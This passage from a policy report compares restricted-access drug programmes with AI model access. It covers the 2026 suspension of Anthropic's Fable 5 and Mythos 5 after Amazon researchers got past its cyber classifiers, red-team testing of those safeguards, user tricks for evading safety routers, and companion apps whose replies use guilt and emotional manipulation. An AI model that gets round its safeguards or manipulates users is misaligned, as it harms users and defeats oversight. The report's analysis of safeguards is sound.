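Patients and families, including a group called The Angry Moms, had campaigned for this, and *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* partly credits their persistence. They had a better case than the alosetron campaigners because clozapine had a large proven benefit and the FDA had commissioned several studies of what happened when nobody enforced the rules.

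### Fast-acting fentanyl and a rule nobody checked

Fast-acting fentanyl comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays. It treats sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take strong opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone without that tolerance. Under a REMS that began in 2012, doctors were therefore instructed to prescribe these products only to opioid-tolerant patients, normally people who had taken the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week.

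Doctors took a course and a test, and signed an agreement with each patient. The pharmacist then checked that everyone was enrolled, but did not have to check the fact that mattered, which was whether the patient was tolerant.

The programme seems to have had some effect at first. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance, according to *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, a study of prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. That share dropped by 22.5%, to roughly 23%, when the programme started, and then kept falling.

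Rollman and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion in *JAMA* in 2019, using manufacturers' reports and FDA reviews obtained through a freedom of information request. In the manufacturers' own analysis five years into the programme, 35% to 55% of patients prescribed the products were not opioid-tolerant. The two studies used different records and definitions, and both could have missed opioids that patients got in hospital or paid for in cash. Even so, there should not have been so many apparent violations of the programme's central rule, that only opioid-tolerant patients receive these products.

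The manufacturers and the FDA had this information and were slow to use it. The FDA did not require doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription until December 2020. The manufacturers also had a conflict of interest, because every improper prescription was a sale. Training does not stop a doctor who understands the rule but is paid to ignore it. In 2019 a jury convicted executives of Insys, which made one of the sprays, of a conspiracy that involved bribing doctors to prescribe it.

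HHS OIG's *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, an audit of records from 2011 to 2017, found that poor data made it hard for the FDA to tell whether this programme, or another for long-acting opioids, had worked. The inspector general wanted the FDA to have a simpler way to punish minor violations, and called for compulsory training for opioid prescribers. The FDA disagreed about the training (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Needs ‘More Streamlined’ REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says*).

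### Few programmes could show that they met their goals

The 2013 audit had already found the same weakness in many other programmes. HHS OIG looked at the FDA's reviews of 49 of them.

| Strictest part of the programme | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on supply | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Plan for informing doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
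| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

So only seven of the 49 programmes were known to be meeting all their goals. The other 42 may still have protected patients. Their most common failing was that patients or doctors scored badly on surveys about a drug's risks, which doesn't show that anyone was injured. The leaflet programmes may have done best simply because they had the easiest goals.

The inspector general's findings about follow-up are more damaging. Nearly half of the manufacturers' reports left out information the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to demand it. Ten reports were late, which the FDA could have punished with fines of up to $250,000 per violation, but it had never taken action over a report. Reviewers had found 22 problems in earlier reports on 11 of the programmes, and 19 of them remained in the next reports. The law also required the FDA to evaluate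 the restrictions on at least one drug each year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only once, for isotretinoin.

This audit is old, but the clozapine manufacturers had similar trouble much later. After the system changed in 2021, they could not confirm reports of severe neutropenia, so the FDA had to commission outside studies to find out how often it occurred.

### What the more successful programmes had

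The four drugs differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the differences in their checks are still instructive.

| Drug | What the pharmacist had to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A recent negative pregnancy test | Few patients could become pregnant, so the record flatters the programme |
| Isotretinoin | A recent negative pregnancy test | The test can't prevent a pregnancy |
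| Clozapine | A recent, acceptable blood count | After 2015 the FDA did not enforce the need for a recent result |
| Fast-acting fentanyl, before 2020 | Enrolment of doctor, pharmacy and patient | Nobody checked for tolerance |

A restriction is most useful when someone can measure the danger before it does harm. For clozapine, the measure was the neutrophil count. The patient's existing opioid dose was a good measure for fentanyl, but the programme didn't use it.

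A restricted-access programme also needs someone who can refuse to supply the drug, preferably someone who gains nothing by supplying it. A pharmacist who can see a patient's test result is better placed to refuse than one who sees only a sticker on the prescription. The alosetron programme also had this problem, because pharmacies kept filling prescriptions from doctors who had not enrolled.

Programmes that can refuse to supply a drug still need an exception for emergencies, because refusal can also harm patients. In the Veterans Affairs records, about one or two in every 1,000 patients who had taken clozapine for more than a year developed severe neutropenia each year. For these patients, having a blood test a week late is usually less dangerous than suddenly stopping the drug. The later version of the clozapine programme let pharmacists supply a patient whose paperwork was overdue, up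 to three times a year, if the patient had a recent blood result. In a correction to its briefing for the advisers, FDA (2024) reported that this and a similar temporary exception had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine.

Signed acknowledgements are much weaker than any of these checks. They are fair to patients, who ought to know the risks, and may prompt a useful conversation. But a signature can't detect a falling blood count, and people often forget what they have signed. In a 2024 survey of clozapine patients and their carers, only 61% knew that a drop in white cells could lead to serious infection and death, while 97% knew that patients had to have regular blood tests, which could protect even those who had forgotten the reason for them.

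Finally, someone has to act on the data a programme collects. The fentanyl manufacturers collected evidence that doctors were breaking the central rule, but for years very little changed as a result. Natalizumab's registry was more useful, because researchers used evidence of the kind it collected to work out which patients were at highest risk.

### What restrictions cost patients

In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine, 60% said the safety requirements had often delayed a patient's treatment, and 71% said they were burdensome for most patients. Yet in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, two-thirds of prescribers said the programme's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Both results leave out doctors who never prescribed clozapine because of the trouble involved, and patients who gave up on it.

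Many people who could benefit from clozapine may not be getting it. About 148,000 Americans collected a clozapine prescription from an outpatient pharmacy in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control, though not all of them should take clozapine. A registry only records injuries among people who get the drug, so it doesn't include suicides by people who never started it.

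The REMS was probably only one of the obstacles. Preusch and colleagues tracked prescribing in the records of 62 American health organisations from January 2024. After the FDA's announcement in February 2025, the average monthly rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from about 10 to 15 per 10,000 eligible patients, but the share of patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder taking it rose only from 6% to 7%.

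Even this modest increase is uncertain. The average number of new patients each month fell from 154 to 140, and the rate rose because the number of eligible patients in the records shrank by about 40%. The missing patients may have differed from those who remained. Clozapine also has other serious side effects, and patients still need the blood tests, which deter some people from taking it however little paperwork there is. The study did not measure neutropenia, so it doesn't show whether ending the programme was safe.

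Restrictions also burden some patients more than others. A weekly blood test that is a nuisance for someone near a clinic may be impossible for someone in a remote area without a car. The FDA's advisers worried that the paperwork discouraged doctors outside specialist centres from prescribing, which would leave rural patients with fewer prescribers.

Even the blood test can be unfair. Many people of African or Middle Eastern descent naturally have low neutrophil counts without being more prone to infection. Until 2015 the American clozapine label had no separate limits for them, so the standard threshold could keep them off the drug or force them to stop taking it even though their counts were normal for them.

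## What happened when models dangerous to other people were suspended?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that attackers would use them to break into computer systems. The suspension was mainly meant to protect people who weren't using the models, whereas drug-access programmes mostly protect the person who takes the drug. GPT-4o's users had to persuade its developer to bring it back, but Anthropic wanted its models back as much as its customers did and had to persuade officials.

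### From release to suspension

Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model in April. It could find unknown security flaws in software and link them into a complete attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, soon expanded to about 40 more US software companies.

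On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and stop the model from answering requests that look dangerous. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his company's researchers had found a way round the safeguards.

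At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic argued instead. At 5.21 p.m. it received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

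The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. The government also counts giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them. Fable 5's users lost access by about 10 p.m. The vetted customers for Mythos 5 lost access too, because Anthropic knew which organisations they were, but presumably not the nationality of each employee who logged in.

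### Did the reported weakness justify the order?

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, reported for Politico that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls reluctantly when he refused.

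The government also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials never mentioned this to the company.

Anthropic's main objection was that weaker models could do the same things. In Anthropic's tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

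Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request before the order and later signed an open letter opposing the order, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the trade publication CyberScoop also judged that the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

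This answers the Amazon report well but the government's fear less well. A classifier that lets through a harmless request might also let through a harmful one, and Anthropic had called the Mythos models too dangerous for general release. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an official who said no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. If so, a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards would matter more than a failure of GPT-5.5's.

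Before the release, however, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had worked with Anthropic to test the safeguards, spending thousands of hours in total attacking them. None of them found a "universal" bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, though Anthropic had warned that someone probably would eventually.

The public evidence therefore supports examining the report urgently, but it doesn't explain a 90-minute deadline. Officials would have had a stronger case if they had told Anthropic in writing what worried them. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws with publicly available AI services in mind.

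### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer can currently build.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5's foreign partners were still waiting for access.

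For the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong".

The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a new one. The testers' verdict is broader, but it also makes the order look hasty, because the Commerce Department forced the models offline and its own researchers then praised the safeguards in place at the time.

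The change led to more refusals for users. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and it said the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably concern other safeguards, since Anthropic built the new classifier for cybersecurity.

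When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It already did this for cybersecurity and biology requests before the suspension. Fable 5 had also launched with a hidden safeguard on requests about developing advanced AI models, and Willison welcomed Anthropic's decision in June to make it visible. Anthropic said visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them. Fable 5's users could see when another model was answering, which GPT-4o's users had wanted from OpenAI.

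Anthropic also promised to let government officials test any model that is a major advance in an area relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before releasing it broadly. It promised to tell them quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. Ratings would depend on how far the bypass goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily someone could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass Amazon found would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when the two sides were arguing about whether the bypass mattered and had no common way to judge it.

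### Who asked for the models back?

Security professionals organised the main public campaign. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. The letter had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*, counted more than 100 signatories the next day, including security leaders from Adobe and Nvidia.

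The signatories said the order had taken the best models away from defenders, while attackers could use other models that were nearly as good. The second claim weakens the first, because defenders could use those other models too and would lose little. If Fable 5 is much better than the alternatives, attackers would also like to have it. The signatories' argument is strongest for Mythos 5, because Anthropic can give it to defenders without giving it to everyone.

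Ordinary users missed Fable 5 as well. One staff member at the software company Every wrote "I miss Fable" after staff there went back to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's Codex. Other people built websites that checked whether the model had returned. One site offered to email, text and phone subscribers as soon as it did, according to a listing on FeedBagel.

There is no documented petition or organised campaign by ordinary users for Fable 5, and nothing like #keep4o. The petition *Stop Killing Claude* is older and objects to the retirement of Claude models in general. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people had time to grow attached to it. Anthropic was also telling users it was trying to restore access, which gave them less reason to organise.

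Public demand probably had a limited effect on the decision. The controls stayed in place for another 16 days after the letter asked for them to end. Sacks had said from the start that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the weakness, and it returned after Anthropic trained the new classifier and government researchers tested it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Both sides also made concessions, with the government accepting safeguards that someone may still bypass and Anthropic blocking behaviour it considered routine defensive work.

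The security professionals may have influenced the order of the models' return, since vetted defenders got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. But officials could also have started with the defenders because access was easiest to control for a list of known American organisations.

Other pressures may have mattered more than the letter. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. Politicians in Britain and France were also using the shutdown to argue that their countries depended too much on American AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong financial reason to settle. These are plausible motives, but neither side gave them as reasons for the agreement.

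Users had a clearer success in July, over price. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it separately. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the change after complaints online, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* reports that it later extended the included access to 19 July. Anthropic could make that concession on its own, and doing so put nobody outside the company at greater risk.

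### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI also gives security professionals access that it doesn't give everyone. Its *Changelog* (2026) announced two tiers of the Daybreak programme on 7 August. Defenders apply to join, and the more powerful tier requires separate approval.

| Access | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public | The same underlying model as Mythos 5, with strong classifiers |
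| Mythos 5, through Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects, with government approval after the suspension | Fewer safeguards, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for finding flaws, studying malware, checking repairs and responding to attacks |
| Daybreak Red | Defenders with separate approval | Specially trained models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, for testing whether attacks on a system would work |

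OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to API customers on 9 July, and the changelog records no earlier period of limited access. Approved defenders who use it through Daybreak Blue presumably get fewer refusals when they ask about security.

OpenAI's two-tier system is sensible because most defensive work doesn't require carrying out an attack. A programmer who wants to check a hospital's software for flaws can use Blue, and only someone who has to prove that an attacker could get in needs Red. Anthropic's programme has depended more on choosing the right organisations, which became harder as it grew.

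According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. These additions damaged officials' trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 was released, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls over a foreign customer.

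### Why identity and need matter for this hazard

A security engineer and a criminal can send a model the same request. Stamos pointed out that demonstrating how to exploit a flaw can give an attacker a blueprint, but also helps a security team understand what to protect. A classifier with access only to the conversation often can't distinguish the two users, so it has to allow both requests or block both. An identity check provides some information about who is asking, and gives investigators a lead if an attack follows.

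Need is also a good reason for access, because the benefits reach people who never use the model. When a water company repairs its software, its customers are safer. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter saying that AI developers should give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Some signatories sell those models and would profit, but the argument is sound if the organisations have staff who can use the models.

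Users can't consent on behalf of a cyberattack's victims, so the consent that matters is the computer system owner's. A hospital gives that consent when it hires a tester to attack its network, and a waiver the tester signs with OpenAI can't replace it. OpenAI therefore limits Daybreak to "explicitly authorized engagements".

Nationality is a poor substitute for these checks. The June order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while excluding the British hospitals that, according to the MP Al Carns, were already using it. A nationality rule may slow a foreign intelligence service, but only if the developer can verify users' nationality, and even then spies can recruit Americans or steal their accounts.

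Vetting an organisation has a similar weakness, because a dishonest employee or a stolen password can let in someone the developer never approved. But the developer can remove one customer without cutting off the others. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly ended a telecommunications company's access to Mythos when the government asked, weeks before the order that shut out everyone.

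## Which access and phase-out designs would hold up for an AI model?

Restrictions on hazardous drugs work best when a test shows who is in danger and someone can refuse to supply the drug to those people. A developer that wanted to keep a risky chatbot available would need other ways to identify users at risk and refuse them access.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A patient with multiple sclerosis can get natalizumab only if a doctor who has examined her agrees, whereas ChatGPT users decide for themselves that the model would help. They may never mention it to anyone who could tell whether it was making them worse.

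Even if a developer appointed a gatekeeper, that person would have little basis for deciding who could safely use the model. Doctors can detect a falling neutrophil count before clozapine makes a patient ill, but no accepted test predicts who will become delusional or dependent when using a chatbot. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of them, and judging a reply is easier than predicting what will happen to a user.

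Companies often don't know who their users are. Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, has asked users to enter their date of birth, which is easy to fake, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site.

A tablet also contains a fixed dose that a doctor can halve, whereas people decide for themselves how much they talk to a chatbot. The developer of OpenCharacter, a small companion site, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026) that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day there and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Time is only a rough measure of exposure, because an hour of help with a spreadsheet is very different from an hour discussing a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spies.

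Anyone with a published model's weights can make a perfect copy, so the model never runs out the way a discontinued drug does when its last bottles expire.

Finally, the FDA can overrule a drug company, but a chatbot's developer usually judges its own product. OpenAI writes and grades the safety tests for its models, decides which models to withdraw and earns the subscription revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should therefore have a legal duty of care rather than voluntary commitments. In Britain, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that it is not illegal to design a chatbot to be sycophantic or addictive. A developer there could run a restricted-access scheme badly, or drop it, without breaking a rule.

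### What carries over

A condition of access should identify the users or moments that make the product dangerous, and someone must check that it is met. Access granted for a transition also needs an end date, or the transition may never finish.

A developer that hosts a model has a large advantage over a drug company because it supplies each reply separately and can change or stop the next one. It can also check conversations for signs of trouble, but this reduces users' privacy, and some companies have not earned the trust it requires. Noé Campo, who runs a companion site called Seewa AI, told the Bureau that he reads his users' conversations, although the site describes their chats as encrypted and private.

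### Legacy access for paying adults

Many campaigners would be content if OpenAI let subscribers choose GPT-4o, as it did until February 2026, and required proof of age in exchange for interfering less. This would keep out most children if the age checks worked. Limiting the model to subscribers would also expose fewer people to it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay.

However, payment is a poor condition for access to a model withdrawn over emotional reliance. People who need GPT-4o to get through the night are more likely to pay $20 a month for it than people who slightly prefer it, so a subscription may select the users the developer is most worried about. It also excludes people who can't afford it, including some disabled users with a practical need. Nor is payment good evidence of age, because a teenager can use a parent's card.

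Payment also gives the developer a reason to keep people dependent. Campo sends users who have been away for several days an automated e-mail based on their last conversation, with lines such as "I miss you". Larger companion apps do something similar. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye to one of the six most-downloaded companion apps, and found that 37.4% of the apps' replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt. OpenAI would face the same temptation if people paid specifically to keep a model they couldn't give up, even though ChatGPT is not a companion app of that kind.

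Charging makes much more sense when expense is the only objection, as with Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic still offers to its paying subscribers.

OpenAI runs another form of legacy access for organisations. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, older models appear in the menu only if a workspace administrator switches them on, and the company describes this as help for a "limited transition period". This lets someone other than the user refuse access, but administrators will probably be thinking about whether the firm's software still works rather than whether an employee is becoming dependent. The page gives no end date for the transition, and it lists GPT-4o as both retired and available.

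### Existing users only

A developer can instead close a model to new users and let current users continue. Companies already do this for ordinary retirements. When Microsoft deprecates an OpenAI model on its cloud service, new customers can't start using it, but customers who have already set it up can keep using it until the retirement date.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own versions of its models, in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new versions. The second step is a good way to identify who still depends on a service, because it relies on what customers have recently done rather than what they say.

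Closing a chatbot to new users would prevent new attachments and spare current users a sudden loss, but the people most attached to the model would still have access to it. Continued access for existing users was less of a problem with the drug alosetron, which was most dangerous in the first month. Emotional reliance, by contrast, seems to grow over months of conversation, so a person who has used a chatbot for a long time isn't necessarily safe.

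The rule is fairly easy to enforce, though people could share or sell old accounts. It works well as the first stage of a phase-out. Making it permanent would mean continuing to run the model for the people it could harm most.

### Safety routing within the old model

Routing based on what the user writes targets the hazard more directly than any condition based on who the user is, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance who is vulnerable. A stable adult can discuss a novel with GPT-4o, and if the same person later writes about suicide, a safer model answers.

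People can get around the router by wording a message to look harmless, or by asking for advice "for a character in a story". The router can also miss dangers that build up slowly. If a lonely man tells the model about his day every evening and gradually stops seeing his friends, there may be no single message that the router should catch.

A router that considered the whole conversation would probably do better. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of whether chatbots can tell a user's age, provides some indirect evidence. When the researchers gave only indirect clues, such as a question about second-grade arithmetic, the chatbots' accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as clues accumulated within a chat. Age is much easier to infer than dependence, and 42% is still poor, so this result supports trying the idea but doesn't prove that it works.

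The main drawback of routing is that it can switch models for no good reason, as many GPT-4o users said it had done to them. OpenAI could annoy these users less by announcing each switch in the chat, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. It could also publish how often its router intervenes and, from a sample checked by clinicians, how often it switches needlessly or fails to switch when it should. People outside the company need those numbers to judge how much safer routing made GPT-4o.

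### Character.AI's age limit and shrinking daily allowance

Character.AI has tried both an age limit and a time limit at a very large scale. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to its statement in Fortune (2025). It also promised a new system for checking ages and other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

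The company consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, and its chief executive said the decision would stand whatever the backlash. That spared its users the uncertain hope that GPT-4o's users had. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still worried that some children might harm themselves when access ended, and asked the state to issue a public warning.

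Some teenagers reportedly used Character.AI for as long as seven hours a day. For them, 27 days was a short time to give it up, and the first step, to two hours a day, was already a drastic cut. There is no good public evidence on whether the gradual reduction made the loss easier or whether the teenagers were better off afterwards, so Character.AI's experience is better evidence about enforcement than about health.

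The results of enforcement were discouraging. The campaign group ParentsTogether said that Character.AI was checking ages on children's existing accounts but not on new accounts whose owners claimed to be adults. A 15-year-old who lost access could therefore have opened a new account with a false birthday. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the site's young users, also called the enforcement weak and reported anecdotally that they were still getting in.

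Other teenagers left Character.AI for smaller competitors. Many asked for alternatives on Reddit, where the Bureau found developers recruiting them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Many such sites ask for only a ticked box as proof of age. OpenCharacter users could connect models that had their safeguards removed. Teenagers who moved from Character.AI to one of these sites may have ended up in more danger, though nobody knows how many did.

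*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, includes complaints that restrictions on minors were too broad. One user wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Others wanted to limit sexual content but leave emotional and creative uses alone. This would address only part of the problem, since a chatbot can encourage a child's despair without saying anything sexual. But they have a point that a ban on all open-ended chat removes useful conversations along with harmful ones.

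### Do age checks and time limits work?

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, an option between full access and a ban, and said it would try to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). According to Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, the system classifies people it estimates to be under 18 as teenagers even if they registered as adults. This should catch some children who lie about their birthday, but it will also misclassify some adults, who then need another way to prove their age.

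A developer must also act on what it detects. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* reports 1,050 experiments run between December 2025 and January 2026 on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, in which researchers wrote messages as children aged 5 to 11 might. When the "child" gave an explicit sign of age, such as a birthday or school grade, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time. None of them blocked the user, although all five companies' policies barred children under 13, with an exception at Google for accounts that a parent supervises. The messages did not come from real children, and the tests came before ChatGPT's teenage version, but the weak point was clearly what the companies did with the information.

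In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Checking identity documents creates a privacy risk for every adult who wants to use the service. That risk may be justified for a model with a known problem, because people who don't want to show a document can use a different model, but it is harder to justify for chatbots in general.

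Restricting access by age is a sensible way to protect children, but it does nothing for a delusional adult. Even a perfect age check would have kept out only two of the eight people at the centre of the first lawsuits over GPT-4o, because the other six were adults.

A daily time limit could help some of the others. If ChatGPT's users resemble OpenCharacter's, a two-hour limit would interrupt the heaviest users without affecting the average person. Models also tend to do worst in very long conversations. Sam Geisler, a lawyer quoted by the Bureau, wants session limits for this reason and thinks nobody should be able to have a 24-hour chat. A determined user could open a second account or switch to another chatbot. The limit would also interrupt people doing long work, such as a novelist on a deadline, so a developer might apply it only to personal conversations, if it could reliably identify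 them.

### Supply through clinicians or researchers

If no one oversees a user's access to the model, a developer could try giving that role to a clinician. A therapist who sees a patient every week can ask about sleep, friends and strange new beliefs, which OpenAI can't see, and could refuse access.

A therapist who approved a patient's use of GPT-4o would be taking responsibility for a model with no approved medical use, no recommended dose and no test of who is at risk. Many GPT-4o users don't have a therapist, and those who do may live in places where an extra appointment costs more than a year's subscription. Some therapists would presumably approve anyone who asked, as some doctors did with fentanyl. Requiring a prescription for GPT-4o would mostly give the appearance of a safeguard, though clinicians might one day supervise a chatbot that had done well in proper trials.

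Giving researchers access is more practical, and developers already do it for other reasons. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, only to organisations it had approved, for internal research by authorised users. Anthropic offers Opus 3 through the API to people who apply, and says it intends to grant access liberally. For a model like GPT-4o, a developer could be stricter and give access only to universities and independent testers that have a written plan, for a fixed, renewable period.

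Such a scheme would be cheap to run because it would involve a few hundred people instead of a few hundred thousand. It would also help answer the questions that make this dispute hard to settle, such as whether the spring 2025 versions of GPT-4o were more likely to reinforce a delusion. It would not help ordinary users, and a researcher could quietly keep using the model as a companion, but a few such cases would do little harm.

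### API-only access

From April 2026, GPT-4o was available only through the API. Keeping the API open protected companies that had built software on the model. Some of them may not know they depend on it, because the model's name can go unnoticed in a website plug-in's settings, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns.

API-only access works as a safety measure by making the model inconvenient to use. People need to be able to write code or find someone else's app, which has nothing to do with whether the model is safe for them. The petition *Save GPT-4o* asks for a "Legacy Interface" for people who can't code, a request that is hard to rebut on fairness grounds.

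OpenAI offers developers some replacements for ChatGPT's safety routing. Since June 2026, developers have been able to request a safety score for each message and reply, and a dashboard shows them which of their users' requests the system has blocked. But developers have to choose to use the scores, and someone who has built a private version of a companion for himself is unlikely to.

A developer could reduce the problem by forbidding companion apps on the withdrawn model and checking accounts that generate a lot of personal conversation. Small private programs would still be hard to spot. API access is reasonable as a short extension for business software, but a developer shouldn't describe it as a safe way to keep a companion available.

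### A fixed phase-out

OpenAI has kept to its six-month minimum notice period for several API models. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3 in June 2026, and for GPT-5.1 in October.

GPT-4o's last two API versions got only three months' notice, as did GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Digital Matters noticed the difference and pointed out that the notice gave no reason. OpenAI's changelog doesn't give one either, and the company has not said it was using its exception for safety or compliance concerns. In an e-mail about an earlier round of shutdowns that year, copied on its forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring models to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose one.

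A safety exception to the notice period is reasonable, because a dangerous model shouldn't stay available for six months. But when a company shortens the notice without explanation, its customers can't tell whether the model is dangerous or just inconvenient for the company to keep running. They need to know, because a business that uses GPT-4o to talk to vulnerable people should react very differently in the two cases.

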